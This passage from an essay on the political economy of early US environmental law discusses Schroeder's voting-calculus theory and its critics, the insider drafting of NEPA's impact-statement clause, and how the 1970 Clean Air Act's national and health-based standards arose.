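Doubling the value a voter places on clean air raises her expected reward from voting by a fraction of a cent. Clean air would have to be worth $2 million to her for *pb*, the chance that her vote is decisive times the benefit she would gain, to cover the cost of voting on its own. A modest rise in *d*, the satisfaction she gets from the act of voting, is enough to make her vote.

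Schroeder argues that the benefit, *b*, reached a record high by 1969, chiefly because people had begun to see pollution as a threat to their health. *Silent Spring* was the clearest signal. Researchers in California were linking car exhaust to smog and smog to illness. Newspapers reported radioactive contamination in rivers in Colorado and New Mexico, and large fish kills in New Jersey's Passaic River from pollution that also threatened drinking water. Demand for a clean environment also tends to rise with income, and median family income, in 1996 dollars, rose from $27,384 in 1960 to $37,485 in 1970, the largest increase of any postwar decade.

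Olson's free-rider argument is, in effect, that the probability *p* is tiny, so a rising *b* achieves nothing. Schroeder's first answer is the Ben Franklin effect, which the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Mark Bonchek named after Franklin's remark that the signers of the Declaration of Independence must all hang together or hang separately. If a project needs nearly every member of a group, each member knows that her contribution is essential. Schroeder concedes that this takes a "razor-edge belief", and it is hard to see why anyone in an electorate of millions would hold it.

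His second solution is an entrepreneur who organises the group. If the group's total benefit exceeds the cost of winning the law plus the cost of organising people, somebody can profit by doing the organising, and a politician's profit comes in votes.

Schroeder treats the cost, *c*, as small, and uses it mainly to argue that many more people would vote for the environment than would pay dues to a conservation club.

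The term *d* is the benefit people get from the act itself. Riker and Ordeshook understood it as a sense of citizen duty, and Schroeder widened it to include the pleasure of acting alongside people one likes and respects. Environmentalism had a hopeful, forward-looking image in the 1960s, and he suggests it looked better by contrast with the Vietnam War, the riots and campus violence. Politicians could raise *d* further by stressing the threat, calling for immediate action and telling people exactly what to do. Earth Day presumably also raised it for a while, by surrounding people with neighbours and classmates who shared their concern.

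Once enough people are taking part for the cause to succeed, someone who joins gets *b* + *d* − *c* and someone who stays home gets *b*, so she joins if *d* is larger than *c*. The value of clean air, *b*, doesn't affect her choice because she gets it either way. This is awkward for an account that rests on her wish for clean air. Schroeder answers that people came to identify with environmentalism because it explained threats to their own water, air and health.

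Critics have long complained that *d* makes the theory empty, because one can say that a person enjoyed whatever she did. Ordeshook, in a 2006 comment on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, replied that nobody objects when hunger explains why people go to restaurants. But hunger is easier to check for than a taste for solidarity.

Schroeder has a better argument, which needs neither *d* nor a large *p*. About 70 million people were going to vote in 1968 and 1972 anyway. For a voter already in the booth, choosing the greener candidate takes no extra effort, and *p* is the same whichever name she marks, so it cancels out. She only has to prefer that candidate's whole platform. Free-riding is therefore not a problem, and environmental voters can win without organising. But she still has to know which candidate is greener, and one vote in millions gives her little reason to find out.

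### How many votes were at stake

Schroeder used membership figures to estimate how much political support was at stake. Seven national conservation groups had a combined 124,000 dues-paying members in 1960 and 819,000 in 1969. By 1972 the total was 1,127,000, including four new groups that added very little. Most of the growth therefore came before Earth Day, as did most of the rise in concern in the long-running pollution polls.

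He then assumed that for every person who joined a group, four people would vote for the environment. That gives a bloc of 4 to 5 million voters, or 5 to 7 percent of the 73 million votes cast for president in 1968. Nixon won that election by about half a million votes.

The multiplier of four is, as he acknowledges, a guess. The total may also count people twice if they belonged to two groups, and many of these voters must have had party loyalties too firm for a clean air bill to shift. But he cites a survey in which 15 percent of the public said they would probably not vote for a candidate whose environmental views they disagreed with. Applied to the 1968 turnout, that would be about 11 million people. Answers about a hypothetical candidate are weak evidence, but they suggest that 4 million is a cautious estimate.

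Schroeder also mentions the usual Earth Day turnout figure as a possible upper limit, but many of those people were too young to vote.

### Why money might not have helped industry

Industry could still have used money to get what it could not win through elections. Denzau and Munger (1986) modelled this possibility mathematically in *Legislators and Interest Groups*. In the model, interest groups can offer only money, voters can offer only votes, and legislators want both to get re-elected. Each legislator in effect has a price for helping a group, which depends partly on how useful he can be, for instance through his committee seat, and partly on what his voters want.

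Suppose a steel company wants a weaker air pollution bill. A legislator whose constituents don't care about the issue risks little by helping, so he will do it for a small campaign contribution. One whose constituents do care will lose votes, so the company must give him enough campaign money to win them back. The company therefore goes to the first legislator. Voters with strong views are represented even if they don't organise, because their views make their legislator more expensive to influence. In the extreme case, where voters know what they want and how each proposal would affect it, campaign money can't buy a legislator's help.

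Applied to 1970, the model suggests that industry ran short of legislators it could easily win over. Most Americans were worried about pollution where they lived, so few members of Congress could be sure that their voters were indifferent. Lazarus quotes Senator Norris Cotton of New Hampshire, who explained in 1974 that he was reluctantly supporting a safe drinking water bill because opposing it was "like voting against home and mother."

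The model's weak point is how much voters knew. They could tell a vote for clean air from a vote against it, especially if somebody like Nader had labelled it, but very few can have known whether a bill should cut car emissions by 90 percent or 70 percent. The model explains why members didn't want to be seen opposing the bill. It gives much less reason to think that voters policed the details, where a company would most want to spend its money. Fights over those details could be missing from the final tallies. Lazarus calculates that major environmental bills in the 1970s passed by an average of 70 to 5 in the Senate and 331 to 30 in the House, but warns that closer votes on amendments may lie behind those figures.

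Weingast (1978) similarly concluded in a thesis on regulatory agencies that unorganised people benefit from an agency as long as the issue affects how they vote, and that producers take over once it no longer does.

### Testing the two accounts

Farber argued that self-interest could not explain the laws and concluded that public spirit must have. Schroeder calls this flawed reasoning "proof by elimination". To rebut it, Schroeder only has to show that self-interest could explain the laws. I think the argument about people already in the voting booth does show this, though it doesn't show that self-interest actually produced the laws.

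Schroeder describes his evidence as suggestive and incomplete. He says he personally believes the laws were attempts to advance defensible principles, and that he wanted to discredit an easy dismissal.

The sharpest criticism of Schroeder came from another law professor, Donald Hornstein, whose *Self-Interest, Politics, and the Environment* compares the Ben Franklin effect to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all cooperate. Each hunter stays at his post as long as he trusts the others to do so. Hornstein argues that hardly anyone would feel indispensable in a bloc of 4 to 5 million, so Schroeder's own estimate counts against that part of his theory. He also objects that once *d* includes the esteem of like-minded people, it may include their shared moral convictions, in which case the contrast with Farber disappears.

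Both objections seem right, but neither refutes the voting-booth argument. Hornstein says little about that argument because he concentrates on how environmental groups formed, where his evidence is good. The Sierra Club organised around wilderness long before smog became a concern, and surveys show that members join because of perceived threats and an appealing ideology. Credit cards and coffee-table books bring in money but do not explain the growth in membership.

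Another of his arguments is weaker. He says that if small groups cooperate more easily, people should have won strong pollution laws from states and cities first, and they did not. But towns like Gary, Indiana, held back because they feared losing their main employer. That fear has nothing to do with free riding, and it matters much less when the law is national.

The individual laws help somewhat in choosing between the accounts. Clean air and water benefit voters directly, as Schroeder's theory requires. The Endangered Species Act protects animals that most voters will never see, yet it passed almost unanimously. Schroeder can count the enjoyment of nature as part of *b*, but Hornstein is surely right that a health motive does not fit this law, and Farber's public-spirited citizens fit it better. The polls are less useful. Most of Harris's respondents in April 1970 said they would pay extra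 taxes for cleaner air. A public-spirited person could agree to that, but so could a selfish one, since a tax makes everyone else pay too.

In *The Puzzle of Environmental Politics*, Cross and Wiener (1998) judged that Schroeder might have given the best explanation so far of the first modern environmental laws, but that neither he nor Hornstein had explained everything. They objected that Hornstein could not say where altruism comes from, why it often disappears, or why it produces one law and not another. The same objection applies to Farber.

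Neither side explains what industry was doing. Schroeder says in a footnote that he has not explained why companies facing heavy costs failed to stop the laws. Voters' anger can't fully explain this, because companies have means of influence besides campaign money, and the coal states had weakened the air law of 1967. Melnick suggests that business is organised but seldom united, since any rule hurts some firms more than others and trade associations often cannot agree. His best examples of companies gaining from environmental rules, such as eastern coal producers and ethanol makers, come from 1977 and later, when the regulations were already in place. Whether industry was similarly divided in 1970 depends on what the carmakers and coal companies wanted from Congress that year.

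## How insiders wrote the National Environmental Policy Act

Four people wrote the part of NEPA that turned out to matter most, the clause that makes federal agencies write environmental impact statements. They were Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University; Senator Henry Jackson, who chaired the Senate's Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs; and two of Jackson's staff, William Van Ness and Daniel Dreyfus. They wrote it between April and July 1969, when hardly anyone outside government was lobbying on the bill, so NEPA is the strongest case for insider expertise among the laws of 1969–73.

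*The National Environmental Policy Act* (Dreyfus and Ingram 1976) gives the inside account. Helen Ingram was a political scientist, but Dreyfus was describing his own work and may have overrated it. The committee's documents and the floor debates support the main steps in their account.

### Caldwell and the divided government

In 1963 Caldwell published "Environment: A New Focus for Public Policy" in a public administration journal. He had noticed that writers on ecology, public health, natural resources and city planning were starting to treat the environment as one framework for solving many separate problems.

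Each federal agency had a narrow job, such as building dams, leasing public land or licensing power plants, and judged its projects mostly by their economic return. An agency planning a dam could put a dollar value on the flood control and irrigation water, but it had no such figure for the canyon the dam would flood. Conservationists also complained that when a dam threatened a famous landscape, cabinet secretaries silenced the Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service, the two agencies most likely to know what the country would lose.

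Reformers had long wanted to merge the natural resource agencies into one department. Jackson thought the functions involved were too varied for that, since his staff had counted environmental programs in 63 agencies across ten departments and in 16 independent agencies. He wanted to leave the agencies where they were and put them all under the same policy.

Jackson wanted an expert to help, but his committee had no money for one. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, he asked Russell Train, who ran a private group called the Conservation Foundation, to pay for Caldwell's services as a consultant, and Train agreed. In 1965 Train had proposed that the president set up a Council of Ecological Advisers. An outside group therefore contributed to NEPA by paying a professor's fees.

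### The paper and the colloquium

Caldwell and Van Ness, the committee's special counsel, wrote a report, *A National Policy for the Environment*, which the committee printed on 11 July 1968. Caldwell wanted a policy that went beyond conserving timber, soil and water to cover people's ethical and aesthetic needs as well as their economic ones.

Six days later the report served as the background paper for a one-day colloquium that Jackson chaired with George Miller, the chairman of the House science committee. Joint colloquiums of the two chambers were very unusual. The participants included five cabinet secretaries, the president's science adviser, the conservationist Laurance Rockefeller and a Harvard dean. Rockefeller complained that planners could state the benefits of a highway or a dam in dollars, but that "no one can tell us the cost of various alternatives" in environmental terms.

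The participants disagreed about how far federal concern should reach, and even more about how the government should organise itself, but they agreed that it should state its attitude to the environment more explicitly. Library of Congress staff summarised the discussion that October in the U.S. Congress' *Congress White Paper* (1968), which went to every member. Jackson and Miller had invited the participants, and all this took place at least a year and a half before Earth Day.

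### One day of hearings

The bill Jackson introduced in February 1969 was almost identical to one he had sponsored in December 1967 with the California Republican Thomas Kuchel. It authorised ecological research and created a council of three advisers to the president. It contained no declaration of national policy and put no new duty on the agencies that built highways or licensed power plants.

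The committee held its only day of hearings on 16 April 1969. Walter Hickel, Nixon's Secretary of the Interior, opposed the bill. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, said that a committee of cabinet members could do the work instead, though senators got him to reveal that it would have little or no full-time staff. The Department of Transportation, whose witness had taken office the day before, also opposed the bill. Train, who had joined the administration by then, was sitting next to Hickel. He supported the bill but could not say so.

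Caldwell told the senators that a statement of desirable outcomes would not be enough, and that the country needed something "firm, clear, and operational". He called the missing element an "action-forcing" mechanism and gave examples:

- Agencies submitting proposals should have to include an evaluation of the effect on the environment.
- Agencies that issue licences, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Power Commission, should have to meet environmental requirements when they do so.
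- The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' spending requests for the president, should look hard at the environmental effects of public works.

Witnesses had a recent reason to distrust mere declarations. The Interior Department had leased the sites in the Santa Barbara Channel where an oil well blew out that January. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA — Reform in Government Decisionmaking* (1972), witnesses repeatedly pointed out that the government had given assurances beforehand that it had considered the environment and taken precautions.

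After the hearing, Jackson told his staff he worried that if Congress created an advisory council over the administration's objections, the president would probably ignore it. He asked them to look into Caldwell's suggestion. The impact statement protected against a hostile White House because it put a duty on every agency, whether or not the president listened to his advisers.

The staff built on earlier laws. Since 1958 agencies planning water projects had been required to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service. A 1966 law barred the Department of Transportation from running a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The staff added a general rule for the whole government.

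The committee's first version required the responsible official to make a "finding" about each proposal. According to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, the drafters intended a short statement to accompany the agency's budget request, and a missing statement would give a budget examiner another excuse to challenge the spending. The drafters seem to have had in mind officials checking other officials, and the commission's account of their plan does not mention judges.

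### Dingell's council

In the House, John Dingell, a Democrat from Detroit, introduced a bill that was mainly about creating a Council on Environmental Quality, a day before Jackson introduced his. Both sponsors borrowed the idea of a council from the Employment Act of 1946, which had set up the Council of Economic Advisers and required an annual economic report from the president. Senator James Murray of Montana had already copied that act section by section in a 1959 bill on natural resources, which died. In a report to the House of Representatives (1969), Dingell's committee also cited a 1967 task force that had made such a council its main recommendation.

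Both men wrote their bills so that their own committees would have jurisdiction. Dingell framed his as an amendment to a fish and wildlife law, so that it would go to the Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, on which he served. Jackson's bill gave its research duties to the Interior Department, which his committee oversaw.

The House bill, which passed in September, had nothing like Caldwell's mechanism. Before it passed, Wayne Aspinall of Colorado, the chairman of the House Interior Committee, secured two amendments. One widened the bill from fish and wildlife to the whole environment. The other provided that the bill would not change any federal agency's responsibilities, which would have undone most of what the Senate had passed in July.

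The final law kept Dingell's council but gave it three members instead of the five in the House bill. The Senate had renamed its own version the Board of Environmental Quality Advisers to avoid confusion with a cabinet-level council that Nixon had just set up.

### The bargain between Jackson and Muskie

Senator Edmund Muskie objected to the Senate bill after it had passed. His reasons were partly personal. He and Jackson both wanted the 1972 presidential nomination, and Muskie's subcommittee had heard more than 1,100 witnesses on pollution in six years, while Jackson's committee had held one day of hearings on this bill. But Muskie also objected on the merits, as he explained to the Senate on 8 October 1969. The agencies that caused or licensed pollution had always put their main job first, whether that was navigation for the Army Corps of Engineers or licensing reactors for the Atomic Energy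 Commission. Muskie thought it was wrong to let them judge their own effects on the environment.

The two senators announced a compromise that day, and the Congressional Record prints its full text. It made three changes that matter here.

The July bill required the official to find that any unavoidable damage was "justified by other stated considerations of national policy" and that any permanent loss of resources was "warranted". The compromise replaced these findings with a "detailed statement" describing the damage, the alternatives and the lost resources, so the official no longer had to justify the damage.

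The compromise also required the responsible official to consult agencies with expertise before writing the statement, and to release it to the public along with their comments. The July bill would have let him make his finding without consulting anyone.

Finally, the senators made an exception for water pollution. If a state certified that a project met water quality standards, the licensing agency would not have to write a statement on that subject. The Corps of Engineers and the Atomic Energy Commission stood to benefit most.

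The bargain with Muskie seems to have changed Jackson's bill more than Jackson suggested when he told the Senate that its substance would be "relatively unchanged". Dropping the finding probably did little harm, because an agency that wanted to build a dam would nearly always have found the damage justified. Public release was a real gain because it gave the project's opponents a critical document. Muskie won public release partly because he was defending his jurisdiction, so the senators' rivalry made the law stronger.

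The Senate and House negotiators met in December and dropped Aspinall's amendment protecting agencies' existing responsibilities. In exchange, the House side got the requirement qualified, so that agencies would have to follow the procedures "to the fullest extent possible". The House negotiators then wrote that no agency could use the phrase to avoid complying.

They also deleted a sentence from the Senate bill that gave each person a "fundamental and inalienable right" to a healthful environment. They feared that such a vague right would bring endless litigation, but the clause they kept led to many lawsuits.

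### What the clause makes an agency do

The result is section 102(2)(C) of the act. Its wording is dense, but each phrase has a job.

| Words in the clause | What they make an agency do |
|---|---|
| "proposals for legislation and other major Federal actions" | Apply the rule when it asks Congress for a law and when it plans to build, pay for or license something large. A private power plant is covered if it needs a federal licence. |
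| "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" | Decide at the outset whether the effects will be serious. If they won't be, it need not write a statement. |
| "a detailed statement by the responsible official" | Put the analysis in writing, under the name of someone who answers for the proposal. |
| "any adverse environmental effects which cannot be avoided" | Admit the harm that will remain after it has done what it can. |
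| "alternatives to the proposed action" | Describe other ways of proceeding, which gives critics something to compare the project with. |
| "consult with and obtain the comments of" | Ask agencies that know the subject, such as the Fish and Wildlife Service in the case of a dam. |
| "accompany the proposal through the existing agency review processes" | Keep the statement and the comments with the proposal, so that everyone who approves it has them to hand. |

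Congress did not define "major" or "significantly". Legislators had said so little about the procedure that the new Council on Environmental Quality had wide latitude to interpret it (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The council issued its first guidelines on 30 April 1970, after consulting Jackson's staff, who had drafted the clause.

### Who noticed

Few members of Congress paid attention to the clause. The Senate passed the bill on 10 July 1969 from its consent calendar, a list for bills that nobody opposes. Jackson mentioned the "action-forcing" procedures in his speech without explaining them, and no senator discussed them. The historian J. Brooks Flippen, quoted by the Federal Highway Administration, found that the debate was mostly about the proposed council and that even Train did not understand what the impact statement would do.

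The December debate was not much better. Muskie warned that the clause would put strong pressure on the Bureau of Public Roads and the Atomic Energy Commission, but he seemed to think that environmental agencies would write the assessments. George Fallon, who chaired the House Public Works Committee and had helped write the 1956 interstate highway law, had more reason than most to worry. He sent Dingell written questions about which committee would receive the president's annual report and whether the council would interfere in individual projects. He was told that the council would not review projects one by one. Fallon did not ask about the statements that highway officials would have to write.

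Some people in Congress did notice the clause. Muskie and his staff read it closely enough to rewrite it. Senator Frank Church of Idaho, a member of Jackson's committee, said in October that it would build environmental awareness into agency planning at the lowest levels, where officials made most decisions. The House negotiators who insisted on "to the fullest extent possible" must have seen some danger in it too.

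Officials had a fair chance to object. In July the Bureau of the Budget sent the committee a letter proposing amendments. Some were to the part of the bill that contained the clause, and the committee accepted those. When the bill reached Nixon in December, no agency advised him to veto it. According to Flippen, nobody in the White House saw the importance of the impact statement, and Nixon came to regret the oversight.

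Dreyfus recalled the administration fighting the bill aggressively throughout, but Train wrote in his memoirs that he and others persuaded the White House to change its position, and that he got permission to testify for Dingell's bill in the House. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, though the White House may have still preferred its own cabinet council while letting Train testify. In either case, the dispute was about who would advise the president.

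Industry hardly appears in the record, probably because the act imposed no direct costs on companies. Electric utilities had something to lose because they needed federal licences for dams and reactors, but they seem not to have foreseen the risk.

Journalists and environmental groups missed it as well. On 2 January 1970, the day after the signing, the *New York Times* barely noted the new statements, and a headline described Jackson as the sponsor of a "Pollution Control Bill". Dreyfus and Ingram add that the environmental groups showed little understanding of what the law would mean.

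This obscurity helped the drafters, since highway and dam builders could have fought the clause if they had understood it. But it also means that the law became powerful partly by luck. Dreyfus and Ingram say that the people who carried out NEPA extended its goals beyond what the sponsors had intended, whereas most laws shrink in practice. Within three years, Caldwell was complaining that everyone concentrated on the statements and neglected the policy they were supposed to serve.

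### Whether the insiders needed the public

The hardest arguments over the clause were between committee chairmen. No environmental group drafted it, and no industry bargained over it.

In *Environmental Law*, the law professor Dan Tarlock traces NEPA to insiders rather than the mass movement. He treats the act as the culmination of early-1960s thinking, when a few cabinet officials, legislators, their staffs and the old conservation groups discussed environmental policy among themselves. These insiders trusted expert agencies to do the right thing once Congress told them to. In his account, the mass movement and its lawsuits surprised them.

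The counter-argument is that insiders could win only because the public had made it politically dangerous to vote against the environment. Schroeder, whose theory rests on voters, says that the lobbying of these years could not have succeeded without environmentalists' power at the ballot box. Several facts support this view of NEPA. One of Train's main arguments to the White House was that the bill would pass overwhelmingly whatever the administration did. Flippen judged that a veto would have been a political disaster for Nixon and that Congress would have overridden it. Jackson's committee told Congress in its July 1969 report that one reason for the bill was growing public concern, which it described as "citizen indignation and protest" over what federal agencies were doing.

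Jackson went further on 20 December, when he called the bill a response to the concerns of the nation's youth. This is weaker evidence, because he was speaking of students who had taken up the cause "in recent months", and his staff had finished the main draft by July.

The failed bills are better evidence. Murray's proposed council died in Congress after 1959, although a distinguished group of senators had endorsed it. Bills that Dingell and Jackson sponsored in the Congress of 1967–68 also failed. Jackson reintroduced nearly the same text in February 1969, and a much stronger version became law within eleven months. Experts had been proposing the council for a decade, so expertise alone can't explain why Congress finally accepted it. The colloquium, the Santa Barbara spill and the election of a Republican president all came between the earlier bills and the law. By then pollution worried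 far more Americans than it had a few years earlier, and a Democratic Congress may have been more willing to impose an advisory council on a president of the other party.

None of that explains the impact statement clause. The House bill is fairly good evidence of what public concern would have produced by itself. House members faced the same voters as senators, and they passed, by a huge margin, a bill with a council and an annual report but no impact statement. Voting for that bill was enough to satisfy constituents who cared about the environment. If Caldwell had not testified, or if Jackson had trusted Nixon to listen to a council, Congress would very probably still have passed an environmental policy act around the end of 1969, but agencies could have ignored most of it.

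## Industry, Nixon, Muskie and the Clean Air Act of 1970

Most companies had ignored NEPA, but they could not ignore the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which required a 90 percent cut in car emissions and health standards set without regard to cost. Coal interests had weakened the 1967 air law, but in 1970 industry lost on nearly everything it cared about, and no senator voted against the bill.

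Some scholars explain the Clean Air Act of 1970 by industry support, because several industries had come to prefer one federal rule to a mixture of state ones. Others point to the rivalry between President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who expected to run against each other in 1972. The industry explanation fits the 1965 law well but the 1970 act poorly.

### Why car makers accepted a federal rule

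In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), the legal scholars E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argue that environmentalists in the 1960s were too weak to get much out of Congress but had won some important victories in states and cities. In their account, car makers and coal producers then faced differing local rules, some of them strict, and accepted federal law as the lesser evil. Federal law can help companies in this position by preempting state law, which means displacing it on the same subject.

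The car makers fit this account well. California passed a law in 1961 requiring a pollution control device on the crankcase of new cars, and another in 1963 requiring exhaust controls. In 1964 a spokesman for the manufacturers' trade association confirmed to Muskie that the 1967 models would meet California's limits. When Muskie asked what harm it would do to control the same exhaust in the other 49 states, the spokesman said none, but that it might be an economic burden. By 1965, according to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, the industry had decided that one federal standard would be much easier to meet than fifty state ones.

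The companies tolerated the 1965 law more than they sought it. They told Muskie's subcommittee that they knew how to control exhaust, though they didn't consider it a serious hazard, while HEW called the hazard serious but said it didn't yet know enough to control it. President Johnson preferred voluntary cooperation until several newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, attacked him for it.

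The Air Quality Act of 1967 gave the car makers more of what they wanted by barring every state except California from setting its own emission limits for new cars. John Dingell of Detroit, who would later sponsor NEPA in the House, tried to end California's exemption as well. Californians protested, and the House voted 152–58 to keep the exemption.

Coal fits this pattern less well. The industry said that HEW's proposed limits on sulfur oxides might end the use of coal in big cities, and Senator Jennings Randolph's clause in the 1967 act made HEW reconsider them. That protected coal producers from federal officials, but states still set the standards for factories and power plants and could make them strict.

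This arrangement soon gave other industries a reason to want national standards too. The 1967 act led to regional public hearings on air quality, at which residents around the country called for much cleaner air than companies thought reasonable. When Nixon proposed national standards in 1970, businesses that had resisted federal control supported him.

The patchwork theory helps explain why national standards met so little resistance in 1970, but companies that want a uniform rule want a lenient one. Federal law already preempted state car standards everywhere except California, and the 1970 law imposed a far stricter limit on car makers without giving them anything in return.

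### Johnston's theory of regional advantage

The legal scholar Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that the older industrial states used federal law against their competitors. By 1970 many people in those states were rich enough to want cleaner air and would have supported local rules, but local rules give factories a reason to leave.

Suppose controlling smoke adds $5 to the cost of a ton of steel. If only Pennsylvania requires the controls, a company can save $5 a ton by building its next mill in Alabama. If Congress requires them everywhere, that saving disappears, and Pennsylvania gets cleaner air without losing the mill. Steelworkers and mill owners in Pennsylvania can therefore join local environmentalists in supporting a federal minimum. Johnston adds a smaller group of allies, people in less developed states who wanted to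 keep industry out but could not win there.

States did compete for factories. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, recalled Governor George Wallace of Alabama advertising in Indiana newspapers for companies to move south, where nobody would mind if they polluted a river. The 1970 law also set national emission limits for new plants but let the states decide how to clean up most of the old ones, which is roughly what an old industrial state would want. Johnston's clearest example is a program that requires advanced controls on new plants in places where the air is already clean, but Congress did not write that program into the statute until 1977.

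He also claims that states were already regulating air pollution wherever it was a problem, so their failures can't explain the federal law. Layzer and Rinfret (2019), in *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution*, report that by 1970 no state had a complete set of standards for any pollutant. Both claims may be partly right, because coal smoke had declined in many cities as they banned garbage burning and homes stopped heating with coal, while sulfur and car exhaust remained largely uncontrolled.

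The votes are a bigger problem for the theory. If the law favoured Ohio and Pennsylvania at the expense of the South and West, some southern and western members should have objected. But only one House member voted against the House bill, and no senator voted against the Senate's. Muskie's subcommittee included senators from Tennessee, Kentucky, Virginia, New Mexico and Kansas. Muskie came from Maine, and his priority when he arrived in the Senate had been to bring industry there. Regional advantage may have made the bill easier to support in Pittsburgh, but it cannot explain why nobody fought the bill on behalf of Alabama. It also doesn't explain the car standards, since cars sold in Alabama had to meet the same limits as cars sold in Ohio, wherever they were built.

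### Nixon moves first

Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman had been teaching him the basics of environmental issues since a boat trip in 1962, according to the magazine Distillations. But the environment mattered much more to Nixon once it mattered to voters. The share of people who named pollution or ecology among the country's most important domestic problems rose from 1 percent in May 1969 to 25 percent two years later.

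Muskie gave Nixon another reason. In July 1969 Senator Edward Kennedy drove off a bridge on Chappaquiddick Island and his passenger drowned, which ruined his presidential chances and made Muskie the leading Democrat for 1972. Nixon told John Whitaker, his environmental policy aide, that he wanted a cleanup that would not hurt the economy. "Don't try to 'out-clean' Mr. Muskie," Whitaker remembered him saying, because nobody could. This account comes from *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, a history by Daniels, Follett and Davis that draws on White House memos, interviews and stenographers' notes of closed Senate meetings.

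On 10 February 1970 Nixon sent Congress a 37-point program on the environment. He asked for national air quality standards and federal limits on factory emissions. Eight days later 29 Republican and four Democratic senators introduced the administration's bill.

Nixon had gone further than Muskie on both points. Muskie had always wanted the states to set their own standards. At the 1968 colloquium on environmental policy, he warned Congress to avoid "the straitjacket of Federal standards", partly because he feared it would set a national standard at whatever the most reluctant state would accept. His December 1969 bill still told officials to consider whether car limits were technically feasible, and his bill of 4 March 1970 would only have refined the 1967 act.

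National standards, one of the most important features of the Clean Air Act of 1970, came from Nixon's administration and reached the Senate over the objections of Edmund Muskie, its best-known environmentalist. This is evidence against the view that environmentalists forced the law on a conservative president.

### The House and the Nader report

A House committee then combined several bills into one, which a member introduced on 27 April, five days after Earth Day. Nixon's bill gave HEW six months to establish air quality standards. The House cut this to 30 days and passed its bill in June.

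In May, Ralph Nader's organisation published *Vanishing Air*, a book by John Esposito on the failure of air pollution control. Nader was already famous for *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the safety of American cars. General Motors had investigated his private life in response, and its president had to apologise to him before Congress. People therefore paid attention when Nader's group criticised Muskie. Esposito called him the chief architect of the "disastrous" 1967 act, said he no longer deserved the title "Mr. Pollution Control", and suggested he resign as chairman of his subcommittee.

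The attack was partly unfair. Muskie had been calling for a war on air pollution since 1964, when it won him few votes. But the 1967 act had failed, and Muskie had opposed Johnson's proposal to include national emission standards in it. His staff director, Leon Billings, organised the response to the book and proudly described it in a private memo.

By September Muskie had accepted national standards and was sponsoring a bill much stricter than the House's. The commission attributes the change to pressure from Nixon, the House and Nader. Muskie had also spoken to 25,000 people in Philadelphia on Earth Day, and a poll published the day after the House vote put him ahead of Kennedy for the Democratic nomination. These events came too close together to tell how much each one mattered.

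Muskie also had a reason on the merits, which he gave his colleagues in a closed meeting on 29 July. If standards protect health, it is hard to defend a weaker one for Birmingham than for Chicago, because people's lungs are the same in both places.

### Who wrote the strict parts

Muskie's subcommittee wrote its bill that summer in closed sessions in the Senate office building. According to Daniels and colleagues, most of the men in the room had little or no environmental record. Stenographers' notes survive for many of the sessions and make it possible to trace several of the main provisions.

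| Provision | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| National air quality standards | Nixon's administration, then the House |
| Standards based on health alone | Muskie |
| A large cut in car emissions | The administration, as a goal for 1980 |
| The 1975 deadline for cars | Senator Thomas Eagleton, with support from Muskie and Senator Howard Baker |
| Language that left officials little discretion | Billings and Thomas Jorling, the Republicans' lawyer |

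Muskie's main contribution was to take cost and feasibility out of the decision about how clean the air should be. He told the subcommittee that controls too expensive by 1970 standards might look cheap ten years later. He also wanted the standards to protect the old, the young and the sick, who suffer from dirty air before healthy adults do.

Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, supplied the deadlines. He thought Congress kept breaking its promises to the public because it never set a date. He didn't claim to know that car makers could meet a 1975 deadline, and he expected Congress to amend the law within a few years. But without a date, he said, the work would drag on into the 1990s. Baker, a Tennessee Republican, added that a date in the statute would protect officials from lobbyists asking for more time. The senators also worried that an impossibly early deadline might discredit the law.

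Baker was also the most convinced that industry could do it. He believed American engineers could solve nearly any problem if the law left them no alternative. Lawyers later called this approach "technology forcing". When Billings suggested in one meeting that the plan might not be practical, Baker told him it was.

The car companies had a hard time persuading this group that the limits were impossible to meet. In 1969 they had settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring for over a decade to hold back pollution control devices. Ruckelshaus recalled that Muskie thought the companies had lied to him about their efforts. During a tense meeting with company representatives, a General Motors technician followed Jorling into the men's room and told him, "We can build whatever you tell us to build." Other people anonymously sent the subcommittee internal company documents that contradicted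 what executives had told it.

These stories come mainly from Jorling, who was on the winning side and told them more than forty years later. But they fit the industry's testimony in 1964–65, when it assured Muskie that it could control exhaust if it had to.

### What Billings and Jorling added

Billings sat next to Muskie and ran the Democrats' side of the work. He said he was the political one and knew nothing about the environment. Jorling had studied ecology as a postgraduate, which was rare for a lawyer, and had taken a job with the Republican senators despite disagreeing with them on some issues. The two rode to work together in Billings's truck and talked over each day's business, so each party had a good idea of what the other was thinking.

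Jorling and Billings both distrusted agency discretion. Jorling thought it "always meant either delay or non-performance", and Billings thought any agency that could be either controversial or weak would choose to be weak. So they went through the draft replacing "may" with "shall" and cutting words such as "significantly" that would let a lawyer argue about what Congress meant. The senators rarely objected.

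The change mattered because an official who "may" reject a state's plan can leave it undecided for years. If he "shall" accept or reject it within four months, he breaks the law by doing nothing, and Congress can let people sue him. This was part of the reasoning that led the subcommittee to citizen suits.

Some people thought that the staff had written the whole bill. The president of General Motors, Ed Cole, told Billings over dinner that no senator on the committee had read or understood it. Cole surely exaggerated, since the notes show senators arguing about dates and standards in detail. Billings said in a 2008 interview that the staff had very little influence, but he was too modest. In *The Muskie Legacy* (Billings 2005), he speaks of the time "when we wrote the 1970 Clean Air Act".

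Billings mentions in that lecture that he helped Baker prepare his remarks for a conference the month before. Historians have since used both men's memories of the subcommittee, but agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

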